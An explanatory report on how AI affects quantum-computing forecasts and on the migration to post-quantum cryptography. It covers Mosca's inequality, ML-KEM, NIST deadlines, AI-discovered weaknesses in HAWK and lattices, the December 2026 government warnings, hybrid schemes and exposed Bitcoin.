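Suppose a system has only two arrangements, with amplitudes a and b, and its energy is −2ab/(a² + b²). The trial state a = 1, b = 0 has an energy of 0. Raising b to 0.5 lowers the energy to −0.8, and raising it to 1 lowers the energy to −1, the minimum.

If the energy were +2ab/(a² + b²) instead, the minimum would need a = 1 and b = −1, and a network that produced only positive amplitudes could not get below 0. In some magnetic materials and molecules, the right pattern of signs across a huge number of arrangements is very hard to find. The program can then settle on a wrong state. The energy it calculates is only an upper limit on the true value, so the result doesn't show how large the error is.

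These networks can be very accurate on small systems. In 2024, David Pfau and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, calculated excited states of a molecule of two carbon atoms with an average error of about 0.1 kilocalories per mole, a tenth of the threshold for chemical accuracy. That molecule has 12 electrons, while the usual model of FeMoco has 113 and the fusion problem has 218. Success on the small molecule is weak evidence that the networks would succeed on the larger systems, because the difficulty depends on how the electrons interact as well as on how many there are.

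### Machine-learned chemistry

A different approach predicts properties directly, without calculating the quantum state. A model trained on many molecules learns to estimate the energy from the positions of the atoms, and can then evaluate a new molecule far faster than a quantum-chemistry program. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset supplies more than 100 million density functional theory calculations for training such models. A model trained only on such data reproduces the errors of density functional theory.

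Researchers can also use machine learning to improve density functional theory itself. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Skala, which uses a neural network for the part of the theory that chemists can only approximate. On a standard set of small molecules, Skala predicted the energy needed to separate each molecule into atoms with an average error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. These results are more than a year old, so newer models may be better.

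AI models that predict molecular energies typically fail on molecules unlike those in their training data. Accurate training energies usually come from coupled-cluster calculations, which work well for ordinary organic molecules but less well for clusters of metal atoms with strongly interacting electrons. Those clusters are also the main targets for quantum computers. A low average error on small molecules therefore shows that AI can solve many easy problems without a quantum computer, but not which of the two will be better for the hard ones.

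AI may be less likely to take over from quantum programs that simulate how a system changes over time. Shirobokov and colleagues write that no classical method for the fusion problem is both efficient and systematically improvable. A neural network can be trained to imitate how a system changes, but small errors can build up over a long simulation.

### Quantum computers as a source of training data

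Quantum companies reply that AI will use quantum computers. Rajeeb Hazra, Quantinuum's chief executive, expects "AI programming quantum computers to get the data they need" (Stevens, 2026, *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center*). Hazra's company sells quantum computers, and he gave no evidence that the data would be worth its cost, but his argument is reasonable. If AI models fail on strongly interacting electrons because nobody has accurate data to train them on, a quantum computer could supply that data.

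The fastest estimate for the smaller FeMoco model is 1.1 hours per energy, on a machine with 1.1 million physical qubits. At that rate, the machine could calculate only about 8,000 energies a year, and matching the size of Meta's dataset would take more than 12,000 years. Quantum results would be more useful for correcting models trained on data that takes less computing to produce, as Reiher and colleagues suggested for density functional theory. They would be worth calculating only for molecules that methods like the Caltech group's can't handle.

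### Adjusting a forecast

For chemistry, the two effects can be compared through the break-even price, the hourly price at which a quantum calculation would cost the same as a classical one. If AI makes the quantum calculation q times shorter and the classical one c times cheaper, the break-even price is multiplied by q/c. For FeMoco, the break-even price is about $3,500 an hour, based on the Caltech group's classical calculation and the trapped-ion machine that Koh and colleagues assume. If AI shortened the quantum program by a factor of 2.5, the reduction it achieved for P450, the price would rise to about $8,750. If AI also made the classical method ten times cheaper, the price would fall to about $875.

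There is good evidence for q on a few problems and very little for c on the same ones. A forecaster should therefore widen the range of dates for useful chemistry in both directions without moving its center much. The forecast date should be somewhat earlier for simulations of change over time than for ground-state energies, because AI has helped those simulations more and they face weaker competition.

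Codebreaking is different because it needs an exact answer and these chemistry models can't factor numbers. Unless AI finds a classical attack on the same encryption, it matters here only if it brings quantum computers forward. The largest estimated reduction in the machine's size comes from the decoder, which would cut the number of physical qubits by a factor of about 1.6. That is 0.7 of a doubling, or 8 to 20 months at the rates Gershteyn and Alber assume. Applying this reduction to the leading estimates may count the gain twice, since they are already based on a fast and accurate decoder. Gu's result makes those estimates more believable, and lowers them only if they were based on a worse decoder.

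Forecasters who already assume that resource estimates will keep falling as they have recently should adjust only a little further for AI, because the 2026 estimates already reflect some of its contribution. There is more reason to move the date earlier if a forecast holds the requirements fixed, as Sevilla and Riedel's did. For superconducting machines, a shift of one or two years is easier to defend than one of five or ten.

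There is too little evidence to estimate AI's effect on quantum hardware. A forecaster would need to know whether AI agents can achieve lower error rates than specialists do, and whether AI-designed chips reach a given target in fewer generations. Until such results appear, forecasts should count a large acceleration among the unlikely scenarios in which useful quantum computers arrive early.

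## What do the uncertain dates mean for security?

Organizations need to replace RSA and elliptic-curve encryption before anyone builds a codebreaking quantum computer, because the work takes years and attackers can record messages now to decrypt later. The first replacement standards are ready, and most US deadlines fall between 2027 and 2035. AI added a second risk in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they have not said which systems are affected or how badly.

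### Why the threat comes before the machine

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted connection today, including the public-key exchange that sets up its secret key, and could later use a codebreaking quantum computer to work out that key and read the data. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a December 2 press release in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

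The first machines could decrypt only a tiny part of what attackers have stored. Modern connections normally create a new key for each session, so breaking one key reveals one session. At 20 minutes per key, Google's design for a superconducting machine could decrypt about 26,000 sessions a year. Its owner would probably choose sessions from diplomats and weapons makers over ordinary people's shopping.

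Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, have a different weakness. A browser checks a website's signature when it connects, so forging that signature ten years later achieves nothing. But many devices accept a software update only if it carries the maker's signature, and some have the key for checking it permanently built in. If a power company installs a controller with a built-in key in 2027 and runs it for 20 years, anyone who breaks that key before 2047 can install their own software on it.

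Upgrading signatures also takes longer to improve security. A computer that accepts both old and new signatures is only as safe as the old ones, because an attacker can choose which kind to forge. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that users are protected only after they stop trusting every vulnerable key.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-writes the annual expert survey on quantum threats, proposed a simple test for deciding when to start. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a machine can break it. If

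x + y > z

then some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose an organization's records must stay secret for 10 years, and replacing its encryption takes 7 years from the end of 2026. If a codebreaking machine arrives at the end of 2037, then z, the time until it arrives, is 11 years, which is less than the 17 years the organization needs. Records sent in 2027 are safe because they no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. Records sent from 2028 until the migration ends in 2033 are exposed. The last of them must stay secret until 2043, six years after the machine arrives.

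The same calculation for other dates shows which years' traffic would be exposed:

| Machine arrives at the end of | Exposed if migration takes 7 years | Exposed if migration takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2023 to 2033 | 2023 to 2029 |
| 2037 | 2028 to 2033 | 2028 and 2029 |
| 2040 | 2031 to 2033 | None |
| 2043 | None | None |

In the first row, nothing can protect the records that attackers have copied since 2023. The organization can still limit the damage by migrating faster, which is worthwhile even without knowing when the machine will arrive. With a seven-year migration, it avoids all exposure only if the machine arrives at the end of 2043 or later. Interpolating between the probabilities that Gershteyn and Alber give for 2040 and 2050 gives a roughly 40% chance that it arrives earlier.

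The inequality treats the migration as a single event, but an organization can replace its key exchange first and its signatures later. If replacing the key exchange takes three years, the right-hand column applies to recorded traffic, even if the rest of the work takes seven.

### The new standards

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

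ML-KEM hides its secret in equations that are slightly wrong. A toy version of the idea uses numbers that wrap around at 101:

1. The owner's private key consists of two numbers, 4 and 7.
2. The owner publishes equations with small errors. For example, 10 × 4 + 23 × 7 is 201, which wraps around to 100, but the owner publishes 99. Similarly, 31 × 4 + 8 × 7 wraps around to 79, but the owner publishes 78.
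3. To send a bit, someone adds up a random selection of the equations. Adding these two gives multipliers of 41 and 31 and a total of 177, or 76 after wrapping around. The sender transmits the multipliers with 76 for a 0. For a 1, the sender adds 50, about half of 101, and transmits 25.
4. The owner uses the private key to calculate the exact total, which is 78, and subtracts it from the number received. If the number was 76, the result is −2, which is close to 0. If it was 25, the result is −53, which wraps around to 48 and is close to 50.

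Anyone could find the two private numbers with school algebra if there were no errors, but no known method can solve the problem in a practical amount of time when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns. The problem is equivalent to finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

A full table of random multipliers would be large and slow to use, so ML-KEM picks a row of 256 numbers and generates the next rows by shifting it. For example, a shorter row (a, b, c) would be followed by (−c, a, b). Lattices with such patterns are called structured. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit. ML-KEM's three security levels use two, three or four blocks of 256 unknowns.

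ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, so one discovery could weaken both. NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### Deadlines and adoption

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. In October, NIST published a timetable for its own standards. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves of every approved key size after 2030, which means advising against them while still permitting their use, and will disallow them after 2035.

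| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems |
| 2029 | Google's target for its own systems |
| 2030 | Federal deadline for key exchange; NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after this year |
| 2031 | Federal milestone for signatures |
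| 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves after this year |

*NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives separate federal dates for key exchange and signatures, while Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition.

By Mosca's test, an organization that finishes migrating at the end of 2030 has fully protected its ten-year secrets only if no machine arrives before the end of 2040. Finishing at the end of 2035 moves that date to the end of 2045. The 2030 and 2035 dates may soon change, because NIST said in December that it would release a more aggressive timetable.

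Adoption is much further along for key exchange than for signatures. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic it received from human users used post-quantum key exchange. Browser makers and large network companies achieved this mostly through software updates that users never noticed. Valsorda writes that ML-DSA for certificates, the signed documents that identify websites, is nowhere near as widely available. One difficulty is that ML-DSA signatures are much larger. The smallest takes 2,420 bytes, while an elliptic-curve signature usually takes 64, and a secure connection normally carries several signatures.

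Older systems and small organizations are likely to take longest to move to quantum-resistant encryption. Alspach (2026) reports in *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* that security experts expect the move to take many organizations several years.

### HAWK and the second uncertainty

In Mosca's inequality, z originally stood for the time until a quantum computer arrives. An organization should now use the time until the first practical attack of any kind, including one that AI discovers and ordinary computers can run. AI could also find a flaw in the replacement cryptography, and the organization would then have to migrate again.

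A result from July 2026 showed that this concern was realistic. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, found the attack in about 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

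The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Other researchers had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether an attacker could find one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of an attack fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before. That would remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK appealing, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

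The attack did not affect anyone's data, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Human researchers have also broken late-stage candidates. In 2022, two researchers broke a scheme called SIKE in about an hour on one computer. The HAWK attack was different because the AI did most of the work, and Anthropic could repeat the approach on other schemes for a similar price.

The same model also made an attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES is the cipher that encrypts most data once two computers have agreed on a key, and the weakened version has 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. The improved attack is still far from practical and does not work on full AES. Claude took a week to discover it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it. If models keep finding attacks faster than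 people can check them, the public may not learn promptly which systems to replace.

### The lattice papers of November 30

Four months later, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind the new standards. One describes a quantum algorithm for structured lattices that is faster in theory than any earlier method. The company had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

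For a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm's running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the number of unknowns in each block. This quasi-polynomial growth is faster than that of any fixed power of n, but much slower than exponential growth. The table compares two simplified formulas that start at the same value.

| n | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2^(n/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
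| 512 | 2^81 | 2^128 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^256 |

The real algorithm would take vastly more operations. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, formed in late November as rumors spread that an AI company had broken important encryption. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. For comparison, Google's attack on a Bitcoin key takes about 90 million Toffoli gates, or roughly 2^26. Earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA need much less work, but they are also far out of reach.

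The standards also limit how much the theoretical speed-up matters. Stronger versions of ML-KEM add blocks but keep n at 256. The new algorithm gains most when n grows, and adding blocks still makes the problem much harder to solve.

CIRG nevertheless expects others to improve the attack, but does not know whether they can make it practical. Anthropic told reporters that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run, though it still ranked them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Other researchers recently used OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, to find slightly better attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. CIRG treats that work as separate.

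The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for relying on unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on the main unstructured systems, with either quantum or ordinary computers. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that these systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into attacking each one.

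CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support. It also asked NIST to prioritize standardizing more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

### The December warnings

On December 2, two days after the papers appeared, the NSA told the owners of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the call for a faster transition.

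On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are separate from the discoveries in the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The two companies did not name the affected systems, so most of what outsiders believe about them is inference.

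| Belief | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet uses | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all confirm it |
| The post-quantum standards are unaffected | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The attack is on 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda's reading of the NSA's technical advice |
| The attack runs on ordinary computers | Valsorda's inference, since officials mentioned no advance in quantum hardware |
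| P-256, a common elliptic curve, is "broken" | An unnamed source who spoke to Bruce Schneier |
| RSA is also affected | Cloudflare's chief executive, who received a briefing, advised people to assume so |

Valsorda's main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, which includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones. The NSA's standing rules for national security systems already excluded 256-bit curves, so the list is weaker evidence than it first appears. A better clue is that the NSA would still accept RSA-2048 in some older systems. By the usual measures, RSA-2048 is slightly easier to break with ordinary computers than a 256-bit curve, so preferring it makes more sense if the curve has become weaker. But the NSA may have made the exception simply because so many old systems depend on RSA-2048.

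Criminals may not be able to attack P-256 even if it is "broken", because cryptographers use that word for any attack that takes clearly fewer steps than the designers promised. Bitcoin's miners together make about 8.6 × 10^20 guesses per second. At that rate, the best public attack on a 256-bit curve, which takes 2^128 steps, would need about 12.5 billion years. An attack with 2^96 steps would need about three years, and one with 2^80 about 23 minutes. Mining machines can't do elliptic-curve calculations, so these times are only a rough comparison, but they show how much the danger depends on the number of steps, which the companies have kept secret.

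In a short statement on December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up, starting with their most critical systems. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no affected algorithm and appeared to be discussing only the published lattice work.

The New York Times reported the same day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA later disputed accounts that it was slowing AI, as *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8.

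In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not confirm the request or announce a pause. They defended their research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also restricted access to their findings and added safeguards to keep their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

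AI companies depend on the same encryption as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their encryption several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical systems. This is stronger evidence of concern than a public warning, because the companies know what they found and have to pay for the change.

### Moving now or moving carefully

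The main argument for moving now holds even without the secret findings. An organization with secrets that must last ten years and a long migration ahead already failed Mosca's test under many quantum forecasts. A classical attack would make its position worse, because eavesdroppers would not have to wait for a quantum computer. Keeping the findings secret may not delay attackers for long. Independent researchers matched Google's withheld codebreaking circuits within three months, and attackers now know there is something to find.

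Soghoian accepts that the migration is necessary but worries about panic. He compares the situation to the rush to fix computers before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change costs more and can take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the transition a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations with sensitive data or complex systems to speed up, but recommended a measured approach for most others. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still recommended adopting the new algorithms quickly.

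Much of this disagreement disappears when the tasks are considered separately. Replacing key exchange on a modern web server often takes only a software update and protects traffic sent from that day on against later decryption, so there is little reason to wait. Changing the signatures in a hospital's equipment or a power grid carries a greater risk of failure, so it deserves testing even under an early deadline. Valsorda, who wants to move very quickly, accepts larger elliptic curves or RSA as a temporary measure where ML-DSA isn't ready.

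### Hybrids and Bernstein's criticism

A hybrid scheme runs an old and a new key exchange together and derives the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both to read the data. The most common version combines the elliptic curve X25519 with ML-KEM. The NSA had long discouraged hybrids because they add complexity, but its December advice allows them, which Valsorda takes as a sign of urgency.

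The best-known advocate of hybrids is Daniel Bernstein, a longtime critic of structured lattices. In the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), he objects to a proposal to standardize ML-KEM without an elliptic-curve layer for web connections. He makes three main arguments:

- New software has bugs. The reference program for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches, because attackers could learn secrets from how long it took to run.
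- Attacks on structured lattices keep advancing. A quantum algorithm can break a celebrated 2009 encryption system that used a single structured block. The designers of what became ML-KEM used several blocks partly in response to such attacks, and Bernstein doubts that this barrier will last.
- General attacks improve too. In 2010, researchers thought that breaking a 256-dimensional lattice would take about 2^150 operations. Years of small improvements have since reduced that figure so far that designers now use much larger dimensions, even for unstructured lattices.

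Bernstein wrote this in June 2026, five months before Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on lattices with several blocks. The result supports his view that the extra blocks give less protection than some experts had assumed. The attack would take more than 2^1000 operations, so it does not show that ML-KEM is unsafe in practice. His argument about software doesn't depend on lattices and would apply equally to a new code-based system.

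The secret findings may weaken the case for the hybrid he recommends. He describes the elliptic-curve layer as a seatbelt that protects users if the new system fails. If AI has weakened 256-bit curves, that protection is less reliable, and the data depends more heavily on ML-KEM. Keeping the layer still adds very little overhead and forces an attacker to do extra work.

As an invented example, suppose ML-KEM has a 5% chance of failing while some data is still sensitive, and the elliptic curve has a 40% chance. If the failures are independent, the hybrid has a 2% chance of failing. Replacing the curve with a code-based system that also has a 5% chance of failing would reduce this to 0.25%. CIRG likewise recommends hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. The risk would be higher than these figures if the same AI models learned to attack both systems.

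For the same reason, CIRG and several security companies recommend agility, which means building systems so that operators can replace one algorithm without redesigning everything else. An organization that replaces RSA with permanently built-in ML-KEM would have to repeat the whole migration if someone found a practical attack on lattice cryptography. With an agile system, it could switch to HQC or another alternative through an update, so the migration time, y in Mosca's inequality, would be much shorter the second time.

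### Coins that nobody can move

Cryptocurrencies are slow to change because no single owner can order an upgrade. Gershteyn and Alber surveyed the 20 largest and found none whose main signing method was fully post-quantum. They estimate that if Bitcoin and Ethereum had started promptly in 2026, they could finish between about 2029 and 2031, which would be soon enough even if a quantum computer able to break their signatures arrived in 2035. They think the main constraint is getting users to agree, not the technology.

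A Bitcoin owner is vulnerable once the public key behind a coin appears on the blockchain, the currency's public record. Some address types show only a fingerprint of the key until the owner first spends from them. Gershteyn and Alber divide the supply as follows:

| Coins | Number | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed and dormant | About 2.3 million | The public key is visible, and the owner is unlikely ever to move them |
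| Exposed but movable | About 3.7 million | The public key is visible, but the owner can move them to a safer address |
| Protected for now | About 65 to 70% of all bitcoins | The key becomes visible only when the owner spends them |

An attacker using ordinary computers could steal the same exposed coins. Bitcoin's 256-bit curve is smaller than the two that the NSA still accepts. On December 3, the day after the government's warning, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year. The coins went to newer addresses that hide the public key.

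No new signature standard can protect bitcoins whose owners have died or lost their private keys. Bitcoin's users will have to decide whether to freeze these dormant coins or leave them for the first person who can break the keys. Freezing them would override the rule that only an owner controls a coin.
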